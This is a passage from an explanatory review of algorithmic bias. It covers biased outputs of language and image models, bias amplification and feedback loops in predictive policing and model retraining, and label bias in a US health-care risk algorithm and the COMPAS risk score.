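| Guilbeault and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Score résumés of older applicants | Men |
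| Guilbeault and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Score résumés of young applicants | Women |

Companies have since replaced all these models, so the results can't say which way a current system leans.

### Training text, later training or the wording of the question?

The wording of a question affects how much bias a model shows. When Bai and colleagues described one person at a time and asked GPT-4 a yes-or-no question, much of the bias disappeared. GPT-4 agreed 91% of the time that a female student should study science. It still approved unfavourable assignments more readily for members of marginalised groups than for others. An employer who asks for a ranking may therefore get more discrimination than one who asks about each applicant separately, and an auditor who tests only separate questions will miss it.

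*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that letting a model reason before it answers reduces implicit bias, but not uniformly.

After the first stage of training on web text, developers usually train a model further on people's ratings of its answers. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the words the models openly associated with African Americans rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. The average for speakers of African American English rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, which could be due to chance. The comparison covered only one model of each kind, so other differences between them could have contributed to the results.

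This might explain why audits can reach opposite results. If later training makes a model speak unusually well of a group when it is named, an audit that states each candidate's race could find a preference for Black applicants, while one that relies on dialect could find the reverse in the same model. Neither Hofmann and colleagues nor Bai and colleagues tested this on real résumés.

Later training can reduce other biases too. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 language models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Models trained only on text tended to favour the writer's own group and disparage others, but only some of the models with further training did so. This suggests that training on text is a source of the bias, since the bias appears before anyone has rated an answer.

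### Which text causes which bias?

Finding a bias in a model and a similar pattern in its training text doesn't prove that one caused the other. Dodge and colleagues came close to a full comparison of the two, using a question-answering model based on T5. They asked it 294,000 questions that forced a choice between two ethnic groups, such as which of two women was a bad driver. The model tended to give Jewish people the good qualities and Arab people the bad ones. In C4, the text used to train T5, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from the New York Times and absent in those from Al Jazeera. Dodge and colleagues stress that they had not shown a causal link.

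To test directly whether certain web pages make a model biased, researchers would train it twice, once with those pages and once without them. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) describes a way to trace bias in word vectors to its sources in the training text, but repeating the full training of a large language model is expensive, and companies often keep their training text secret.

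No one has yet established why language models show dialect prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that models learn it partly from writers who mock African American English online, and that developers remove open racism but not this kind. Alternatively, models may see too little ordinary writing in the dialect to offset the mockery. Developers would need to remove mocking pages from the training data in the first case and add ordinary writing in the dialect in the second, but no one has yet run an experiment to distinguish between the two explanations.

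## How can a system make an inequality larger than it was in the data?

Ntoutsi and colleagues claim that systems such as the Web amplify the biases people put into them. Sometimes a model's outputs differ more between groups than its training data did after a single round of training, which researchers call bias amplification. In other cases, there is a feedback loop in which the outputs become part of the data for the next round of training, and the difference can grow each time.

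### From scores to decisions

The postcode model from the hiring example can amplify a bias in one round of hiring. It was trained on the decisions of managers who had hired 400 people from group A and 250 from group B, so 62% of the hires were from group A. It gave everyone in postcode 1 a score of 0.77 and everyone in postcode 2 a score of 0.53. If the firm fills 500 places from the highest scores, they all go to postcode 1, where 90% of the applicants are from group A. If it fills 650 places, as the managers did, 150 would go to postcode 2, and group A would still get about 72% of the total.

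Ranking causes the extra inequality, because everyone in one postcode gets a place before anyone in the other does, even though their scores differ only moderately. The scores differ less between the groups than the managers' decisions did. If the firm instead held a lottery in which each applicant's chance was proportional to their score, only 57% of the places would go to As.

### Guessing the likelier label

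Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, found a similar effect in software that labels photographs. They used imSitu, a collection of web images with labels for the activity and for who is doing it. Women were the cooks in 67% of the training set's cooking pictures. The trained model labelled the cook as a woman in 84% of new cooking pictures.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the cook's sex is clear in half of the pictures, and the model labels all of those correctly. In the other half, guessing "woman" is right two times out of three, so a model that picks the more likely label will choose it every time. It then labels 67% of the clear pictures and 100% of the unclear ones as showing women, or about 84% overall.

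Cooking is an extreme case. Across 212 activities, the skew towards one sex grew by an average of 5 percentage points, though it grew for fewer than half of them. In MS-COCO, another image collection, the skew for 66 kinds of object grew by an average of 3.6 points. Larger skews tended to grow more, with an average increase of 7.2 points among activities where one sex made up over 70% of the people in the training pictures.

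Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the model's labels to keep each activity's proportions close to those in the training data. This reduced average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects while accuracy barely changed, so at least that much of the amplification had added almost nothing to the labels' accuracy.

### Which design choices matter

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues created an artificial inequality they could control to find out what makes amplification stronger. They took a set of small photographs and randomly assigned each kind of object shown to one of two classes. They then inverted some of the photographs, so that inverted and ordinary ones stood for two social groups. In one version, 20% of the photographs in one class and 80% in the other were inverted, so a model could predict the class correctly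 80% of the time just by checking for inversion.

Models amplified the bias most strongly early in training, when they had learned to spot inversion but not yet to recognise the objects. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the model predicted inversion and the objects defined the groups, the bias shrank early in training. They confirmed the pattern by blending two photographs, one showing the class and the other the group. Amplification appeared mainly when the group was easier to see than the class.

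Amplification also depended on model size. The smallest models amplified bias because they relied on the easiest cue, but amplification rose again in the largest models. Hall and colleagues suggest that large models can learn both cues and use group membership to make their predictions more confident. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) shows mathematically that model size can also determine whether longer training increases or reduces a bias.

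These results suggest a particular risk in hiring, since a person's sex may be easier to infer from a résumé than their ability. But Hall and colleagues tested only image models with two classes and two artificial groups, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends.

### When the comparison exaggerates the effect

Measuring amplification requires comparing a model's outputs with the right part of its training data. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from written prompts with the captioned web images used to train it. For 62 occupations, they measured how far the share of women was from 50% in each set. Women appeared in 25% of the training pictures of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones, an amplification of 15 points.

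However, many training captions mention the person's sex, and the prompts did not. People seem to mention it more often when it is unexpected. For example, captions stated the person's sex for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics and 30% of those of male mechanics. Women made up 40% of the engineers in pictures whose captions mentioned sex, and 10% of those in the other pictures. A prompt such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" resembles the captions that don't mention sex, and the generated pictures matched that part of the data.

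| What Seshadri and colleagues compared | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Standard prompts with all captions naming the occupation | 12.6 points |
| Standard prompts with captions that don't mention sex | 8.7 points |
| Standard prompts with the most similar captions | 6.8 points |
| Standard prompts with the most similar captions that don't mention sex | 4.4 points |
| Prompts copied word for word from the captions | 0.7 points |

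The last figure understates the amplification, because many of the copied captions specified which sex to draw. For copied captions that didn't, the amplification was about 2 points. Some amplification also remained unexplained for the standard prompts. Seshadri and colleagues therefore greatly reduced the apparent effect but did not eliminate it.

The explanation makes no difference to someone who asks for a picture of an engineer, because nine in ten pictures will still show a man. It matters to developers because, if the program has learned an accurate pattern from captions that don't mention people's sex, rewriting the captions may help more than changing how the program learns.

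### Patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to recommend where to send patrols. Officers record the crimes they find there, and the software uses those records in its next forecast. This cycle can cause errors even if officers accurately record everything they see, though arrests are a faulty measure of crime for other reasons too.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this cycle as an urn of coloured balls. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but district A has 60 past records and district B has 40, so the urn contains 60 red balls and 40 black ones. Each day, the department draws a ball, sends its only officer to the matching district, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

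After the first crime is on record, the urn holds 101 balls, and the expected number of red ones is 0.6 × 61 + 0.4 × 60 = 60.6, which is still 60%. The same calculation applies at every later step, so the expected share stays at 60%, although the correct figure is 50%. On average, the loop neither corrects the original error nor enlarges it. In any one city, the share drifts up or down by chance before it settles. Its final value is a random draw from the Beta(60, 40) distribution, which has a mean of 60% and puts about 95% of results between 50% and 70%.

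If the department instead always patrols the district with more records, district A gets every patrol and district B stays at 40 records. After 100 more recorded crimes, A has 160 of the 200 records, or 80%. After 900 more, it has 96%, and its share tends towards 100%. As with the postcodes, always choosing the higher number widens the gap, while a lottery would not.

Assigning patrols by lottery, with each district's odds proportional to its recorded crime, doesn't always keep the inequality from growing. Ensign and colleagues prove that if crime differs between the two districts at all, the district with more crime will eventually get all the patrols. For example, if an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B, a patrol in B adds slightly more records on average than a patrol in A, and those records bring more patrols to B.

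But this can take a very long time. Suppose both districts start with 100 records. Leaving chance aside, B's share reaches 60% when B has about 8,650 records, and 90% only when it has about 3 trillion. It happens much faster if the software discards old records, because new ones then carry more weight. PredPol, a commercial system, works roughly like this. Its model treats crimes like earthquakes, so each recorded crime raises the predicted risk nearby for a while and then gradually loses influence.

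### Evidence from Oakland and Baltimore

In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated the use of PredPol in Oakland. According to Ensign and colleagues, Lum and Isaac trained the software on police records and compared its forecasts with an estimate of drug use based on public health data. When the crimes that patrols discovered went back into the data, the software kept sending officers to the same neighbourhoods, and its forecasts moved away from the estimated pattern of drug use.

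Ensign and colleagues used the same data in their urn model, in which each record had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The two districts with the most records began with 609 and 379. Based on estimated drug use, the district with 609 should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but in the simulation it ended up with all of them.

Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can call the police from a district that has no patrol. If these reports count as much as officers' discoveries, the paper's formula gives the busier district about 60% of the patrols, only slightly above the correct share. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in every district. If people in one district are less willing to call the police, the reports introduce a different error by understating crime there relative to other districts.

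The paper also gives a correction for the discovered crimes. If 90% of patrols go to district A and 10% to district B, the department discards 90% of the crimes officers discover in A and 10% of those in B. If both districts have equal crime, A produces nine times as many records, but the department keeps only one in ten of them and nine in ten of B's, so both contribute equally. In simulations, this brought the urn's shares close to the correct ones, and PredPol's forecasts varied around them. The correction relies on officers finding crime at its true rate wherever they go, so it can't fix inaccuracies that arise when officers treat people differently.

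*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found that feedback concentrated patrols in simulations of Baltimore, as it had in Oakland, but the results went against the assumption that such systems are biased specifically against Black neighbourhoods. Predictive policing was still fairer and more accurate than hotspot policing, which sends officers to places with a high concentration of past crime. But its bias grew faster in most scenarios, and the rankings could change with the length of the simulation. A short trial could therefore favour a system that does worse over several years.

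Evidence from actual use is harder to interpret. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes an investigation by The Markup, a news organisation, into crime predictions in the United States. The software often made many times more predictions for neighbourhoods that were not mostly white. A feedback loop could produce this pattern, but so could real differences in crime, or records that were unequal before the software was introduced. To tell these apart, researchers would need to follow the forecasts over time and compare them with a measure of crime that doesn't depend on where officers go.

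### Training on what earlier models produced

Feedback can also occur when people post a model's outputs online and developers collect them as training data. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of a program that tags photographs of women in hospitals. Suppose two-thirds of these women are nurses, one-third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A program that always chooses the more likely tag will tag them all as nurses. If users post the tagged pictures, the next version will learn from data with a higher share of nurses. A program that chose "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time would make more mistakes about individual women, but it would keep the original proportions.

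In an experiment with the imSitu photographs, researchers repeatedly added new pictures, some labelled by people and others by the latest model, and then trained a new model. In activities where women made up 60% to 80% of the people, or about 70% overall, the first model labelled 90% of the people as women. After 16 rounds, the figure was 95% when half of the new labels came from models and 97% when 80% did. Activities that were mostly male also became more male. Most of the increase came from the first round of training, and later rounds pushed the share close to its maximum.

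The method of choosing an answer also matters when a system generates text. Taori and Hashimoto had versions of GPT-2 complete sentences, then trained new versions partly on the results. They compared beam search, which looks for the most probable text, with nucleus sampling, which picks at random from the more probable words. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks, which they used as a sign of repetitive writing, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search but only from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling.

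A small group can also disappear from generated data. Suppose a group makes up 5% of a population, and each new dataset consists of 20 random draws from the previous one. The first new dataset has a 36% chance of including no one from the group, and if that happens, no later dataset can include them either. Real datasets are far larger, but models that generate images also tend to lose rare cases when they are trained on each other's output.

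Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, trained chains of models, each learning from the outputs of the one before. Some models generated images, and others labelled them. A chain that combined both kinds of feedback on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, lost 15% in accuracy, and the minority group disappeared. They also found that a chain can become unfair even if its original dataset was unbiased. Users can make this worse by leaving a service that works badly for them, because the next dataset then contains fewer people like them.

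*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that when language models were repeatedly trained on artificial biographies, differences between demographic groups grew well before the usual signs that a model was deteriorating. The effect was strongest when models kept training on their own output. The gaps grew even while perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, was improving, so a developer who checked only text quality would have missed the problem.

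### People who learn a system's bias

People can in turn learn from a biased system, which creates a feedback loop. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average face was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An AI trained on their answers gave that label to 65% of new sets.

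To see why, Glickman and Sharot trained the same kind of AI on labels of varying quality. The last two columns show how far the share of "more sad" exceeded 50%.

| Training labels | Share of labels that were correct | Excess in the labels | Excess in the AI's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct labels with a small shift | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
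| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random labels with a small shift | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The same small shift had very different effects because the AI can learn to answer from the faces only if the labels are reliable. If the labels are random, it does best by always choosing the slightly more common one, which is an extreme version of the cooking example. This suggests that amplification should be strong where human judgements are inconsistent, as they often are in hiring.

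A new group of 50 people then judged each set, saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Before working with the AI, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with it, they averaged 56.3%, and 61.4% in the final block of trials. These figures count only the answers people gave before seeing the AI's answer to the same set, so people had picked up the AI's tendency rather than just copying its answers.

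People who saw answers from other people did not become more biased, partly because those answers were less biased than the AI's. The source also mattered. When Glickman and Sharot presented the AI's answers as another person's, participants still became more biased, but less than when they were told the answers came from an AI.

In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. A program that overestimated by 25 percentage points on average raised people's own estimates by only about 2 points, but they underestimated how much it had influenced them. An accurate program reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, so a program can make people more accurate as well as more biased.

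Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, which drew white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. They asked 100 participants which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, both before and after the participants saw some of these pictures. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%.

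The participants answered soon after seeing pictures that the researchers had described as showing financial managers, so some may have treated the pictures as a hint. Glickman and Sharot do not know how long the effect lasts. They also didn't train a new AI on the answers of the people the first one had influenced, so their experiments covered only one turn of the loop. The results show that each step can happen, but not that the bias would keep growing.

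### When a loop settles or narrows a gap

Taori and Hashimoto proved that some loops have a limit. Suppose that in each round people label *m* new examples and the model labels *k*. If training on any such dataset shifts the bias by no more than *δ*, and this error doesn't grow as the dataset does, the total amplification can never exceed

*δ* × (*m* + *k*) / *m*.

If the model labels 80% of the new examples, the fraction equals 5, so an error of 1 percentage point cannot grow beyond 5 points, however many rounds follow. In the experiment with the imSitu photographs, the first model's error was 20 points. Even if people supply half of the labels, the formula allows 40 points of amplification, which would take the share of women from 70% to an impossible 110%, so the limit offers no protection. It also offers none if people stop adding labels, because *m* is then zero.

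In a test with animal pictures, the loop was stable. Half of the training pictures showed dogs, and after 90 rounds the share that the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points, although models had supplied 80% of the new labels. Accuracy improved as the dataset grew. The formula assumes that the model does not influence the people who add new labels, but Glickman and Sharot's results suggest that this may not always be true.

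A loop can move a model further from its data in either direction. In the sentence experiment, the share of toxic completions from beam search fell from 14.5% to 11.5%. The first model's text was already less toxic than its training data, and training on that text continued the trend.

Developers can also use a loop to narrow a gap on purpose. Wyllie and colleagues chose training examples for each new model that covered every combination of group and label, which reduced the unfairness that built up from one model to the next. This requires knowing or estimating people's groups and deciding what mix is right.

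Another approach is to collect information that the system's own choices would miss. Ensign and colleagues point out that if the department chose a district at random each day, ignoring its records, it would learn that the two districts have equal crime. The exploring algorithm that Li and colleagues tested for hiring follows a similar principle. It chose a larger share of Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had, while the standard model chose a smaller share.

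## What happens when a recorded number stands in for the thing that matters?

An exploring algorithm adds records about people a system would otherwise overlook, but this helps only if the records measure the right thing. Hospitals, for example, want to know which patients will need the most care, but they record what each patient's care cost. One widely used program predicted cost instead of need. It ranked Black patients the same as white patients who were less sick, even though it didn't use race and its cost predictions were accurate.

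### A program that predicted costs

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Each place is expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to help choose who gets one. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one such product at a large academic hospital. They had its inputs, scores and label, as well as the patients' later medical records, whereas outside researchers can usually see only what commercial software recommends. The data covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, all of them insured.

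The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict total medical costs the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted risk for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Black patients were much sicker than white patients, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2, but their average score was only slightly higher (the 52nd percentile compared with the 50th). An auditor who compared only the average scores would have seen no disadvantage. Among patients who scored at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white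 patients with the same score.

Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated an algorithm without this gap. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Why accurate predictions were biased

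A score is well calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. The algorithm was close to well calibrated for costs. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, which made scores based on predicted cost a misleading measure of illness. Suppose, for simplicity, that hospitals spend $2,000 a year on each chronic condition of a white patient and $1,600 on each condition of a Black patient. A model that predicts cost perfectly would then give $8,000 for both a white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five. While the spending gap lasts, a model can score equally sick patients equally only by overestimating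 Black patients' costs or underestimating white patients' costs.

The algorithm could reproduce the gap without using race because its features included each patient's past costs. This is another case where the data still contains information about a group after the group column is deleted.

This is label bias, which means that the error in a label differs between groups, so people who are alike in what the label is supposed to measure are recorded differently. Like Amazon's hiring file, the bills could be accurate records and still be a poor measure of something else. They became a biased label only when developers used them to measure illness.

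The study couldn't establish exactly why spending differed. Even insured patients may lack transport, childcare or time off work, and these obstacles affect poorer people more. Relations with doctors may also matter. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. The patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care from Black doctors. In the study's own data, Black patients had lower costs for specialists and planned hospital surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, a pattern consistent with late treatment.

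### What changed when the label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race. The models differed only in the label they predicted, which was total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of active chronic conditions. Each model then scored patients left out of training, and the table describes the 3% it scored highest.

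| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, but the models differed much less in performance than in whom they selected. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of those selected.

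According to Obermeyer and colleagues, these programmes don't save money overall, even though that is part of their purpose and a reason an insurer might still prefer the cost label. They mainly prevent medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A patient who will have an expensive but unavoidable operation may therefore gain less from a place than one whose diabetes is getting out of control.

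The best model's 26.7% is well below the simulation's 46.5%, partly because the simulation used patients' actual health that year, which no hospital knows when it allocates places. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because someone has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, this count will also understate their needs. Both the hospital and the study assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme, but the experiment didn't test this.

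### What happened to the algorithm

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million commercially insured patients, and confirmed the bias. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer kept the same features and training method but used a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758, an 84% reduction. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped that a future version of the product would include such a change, but the paper doesn't report a finished replacement.

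The paper did not name the product, but New York officials identified it as UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. The officials sent the company a letter dated 25 October 2019, the day after the study appeared online, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it.

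The wider practice seems to have continued after the scandal. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024), Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel still described algorithms for these programmes as often designed to predict spending. They didn't survey the industry, so this doesn't show how many companies have changed their labels.

### Constructs and how to test a measure

Social scientists have long studied quantities that nobody can observe directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that developers of algorithms should borrow their methods. A construct is an abstract idea such as socioeconomic status, a teacher's effectiveness or a patient's need for care. To operationalise it, a researcher chooses observable facts and a rule for inferring the construct from them. The simplest rule treats one fact as if it were the construct, as the health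 algorithm did with cost.

More data doesn't help when errors differ systematically between groups, as they did in the ratings in the story of the two engineers. For example, Jacobs and Wallach cite research that found both men and women exaggerate their height on dating websites, but men exaggerate more often and by larger amounts.

One check on a measure is whether it's reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when what it measures hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with 26 years of experience whose effectiveness score, based on pupils' test results, was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability rarely changes that much in a year. But a reliable measure can still be wrong. A hospital bill shows the same total every time someone reads it, whether or not that total reflects how sick the patient was.

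Construct validity concerns whether a measure captures the intended concept. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven parts and stress that it is a matter of degree. The table applies these parts to cost as a measure of the need for care. The rows for convergent and hypothesis validity are worked out from Obermeyer and colleagues' figures.

| Kind of validity | What it asks | Care costs as a measure of need |
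|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Yes, because sicker people usually cost more |
| Content | Does the measure cover the construct and nothing else? | No, because cost also depends on access to care |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures? | Broadly, since costs rise with the number of illnesses |
| Discriminant | Does it avoid capturing something else? | No, because it partly reflects racial differences in access |
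| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that it doesn't include? | Not equally well, because Black patients with the same predicted cost were sicker |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already know? | Only partly, because Black patients cost 12% more on average but had 58% more chronic conditions |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Sicker Black patients lose places to healthier white patients |

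The tests that people are most likely to try first don't show that cost is the wrong label. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted costs. That kind of test treats cost as the correct answer, so it can't reveal the mistake. For this reason, *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) describes the problem as harder to detect than other sources of algorithmic bias.

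Researchers have since applied the same ideas to the tests that developers use to judge AI models. Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, point out that accuracy at predicting the next word is a poor stand-in for whether a person understood the answer to a question. They argue that a measure may suit some communities better than others, so a model's score can improve without the model getting better for everyone. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, still receives limited attention in AI evaluation.

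### Rearrest as a label for crime

COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe, scores defendants in American courts from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest for a misdemeanour or felony within two years. This definition misses crimes that don't lead to an arrest and includes mistaken arrests.

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly scored white defendants as low risk more often. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high score meant the same for both groups, because the police rearrested high-scoring Black and white defendants at the same rate. An invented example with 1,000 people in each group shows how both sides could be right.

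| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrests among people with high scores | 450 of 750 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Rearrests among people with low scores | 50 of 250 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| High scores among people without a rearrest | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 600 (33%) |

The first two rows support Northpointe, and the last supports ProPublica. The results differ because the police rearrested 50% of group A and 40% of group B. Several researchers have proved that when these rates differ, no score can pass both tests, except in special cases such as perfect prediction. Jacobs and Wallach therefore see the dispute as one about what fairness means, which mathematics alone can't settle.

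Both sides also counted rearrests, and neither test shows whether rearrest is a fair measure of crime. Suppose that 60% of each group reoffended, but the police arrested five in six of group A's reoffenders and only two in three of group B's. That would produce the rearrest rates in the example, 50% and 40%, even though both groups reoffended at the same rate. The score would still pass Northpointe's test while rating group A as riskier.

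There is evidence that police records can differ even where behaviour is the same. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study of Seattle, where concentrating police in certain places led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. Another study used mobile phone movements to measure speeding, and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after accounting for how much people sped. If police patrols also follow past records, the error can feed into later data.

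Jacobs and Wallach write that COMPAS can only make racist policing worse, which is too strong as a general conclusion about scores based on arrests. The size of the error depends on the offence and the place, and a judge without the score may rely on the same arrest record. But a court can't assume that the error is small just because the score predicts rearrest well.

### The stroke model

*Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017) showed that a medical diagnosis can be a misleading label too. Mullainathan and Obermeyer searched electronic health records for the facts that best predicted a future stroke. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) explains that several of the strongest predictors, including accidental injuries, harmless breast lumps and colonoscopies, made little medical sense.

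A feature can help predict a stroke without causing one, but these features mostly identified people who used health care a lot, and so did the stroke label. A stroke is a loss of blood supply to part of the brain, but the data contained only billing codes. For a stroke to appear there, the patient had to get to a doctor, the doctor had to order the right tests, and someone had to enter the code. Insurance, time off work and the doctor's prejudices can affect those steps.

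Suppose 2% of people have a stroke, regardless of how often they see a doctor, and doctors record 90% of strokes among frequent patients but 50% among people who rarely seek care. The recorded rates are then 1.8% and 1.0%. A model trained on these records will rate frequent patients as nearly twice as likely to have a stroke, and the test data will appear to confirm it. If a hospital used the scores to decide who gets preventive treatment, it would favour the people who already received the most care.

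Mullainathan and Obermeyer stress that health data measures both features and outcomes imperfectly. In this case the two errors reinforced each other, because people who rarely saw doctors had few past diagnoses for the model to use as features, and their strokes were also more likely to go unrecorded.

### When extra features make predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed that when a label is a proxy, adding a feature to a model can improve predictions of the proxy but worsen predictions of the real outcome. This means the argument for the "kitchen sink" approach can fail. Many data scientists advise giving a model every available feature because a useful one improves the predictions and the model can ignore a useless one.

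Two hypothetical men each have two past arrests. The first has committed 10 offences in a district where the police make an arrest for one offence in five. The second has committed 20 in a district where they make an arrest for one in ten. In both districts, the average resident with a criminal record commits 10 offences, and over the next few years each man's number of offences moves halfway towards that average. The first man therefore commits 10 more offences and the second commits 15, but the police can expect to arrest the first man twice and the second only 1.5 times.

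A model that uses the district will correctly predict more arrests for the first man. A judge who takes the prediction as a measure of crime will treat him as the more dangerous of the two, when the opposite is true. A model without the district gives both men the same score, which is still wrong, but less so.

In the general case, a model is trained on a proxy *Y′* to predict a true outcome *Y*. It uses a set of features *X* and could also use an extra feature *Z*. Leaving out *Z* gives better predictions of *Y* if, among people with the same *X*, *Z* is on average positively related to one of *Y* and *Y′* and negatively related to the other. This version of the result assumes that the prediction changes linearly with *Z*. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to the features, the usual advice to include more features generally holds.

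A developer can calculate how *Z* relates to the proxy, but usually has no data on how it relates to the truth. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues ran into this problem with 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county. They trained one model to predict rearrest from a person's age and number of past arrests, and another that also used whether the latest arrest had happened in a heavily policed area. Since nobody knew who had really reoffended, they simulated it with the formula

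chance of reoffending = 1 / (1 + e^(−*v*)), where *v* = −1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + *ρZ*.

Here *Z* is 1 for a heavily policed area and 0 otherwise, and *ρ* is an assumption about how offending differs between the two kinds of area for people of the same age with the same arrest record. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the chance is 43% outside the heavily policed areas. Inside them it is 21% if *ρ* is −1 and 67% if *ρ* is 1. The model without location predicted the simulated crimes better when *ρ* was negative, and the model with location did better when *ρ* was sufficiently positive. The arrest data can't show which assumption is right, so choosing the features requires some knowledge of how the police in that county work.

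The health data allowed a firmer test because it included a measure of illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used an artificial version of Obermeyer and colleagues' records, released to protect patients' privacy, and trained two models to predict future costs. One used 150 features, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic facts such as age, sex and race. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model selected more of these patients, and more Black patients, at every programme size they tried.

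Past costs predict future costs well partly because they show how easily someone gets care. Without them, the model relied more on current health. Dropping features therefore removed some of the label's bias, whereas deleting the group column in the hiring example left most of the managers' prejudice in place. A developer who can't get a better label may still be able to improve the result by leaving out features that mainly predict the label's error.

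### The case for using a flawed label

None of this shows that hospitals or courts would do better without algorithms, since people would still have to make the choices, and they make errors too. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients the hospital enrolled, after doctors had considered the scores, with those whom two of their own models would have selected for the same number of places.

| How the hospital fills the places | Black share | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
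|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
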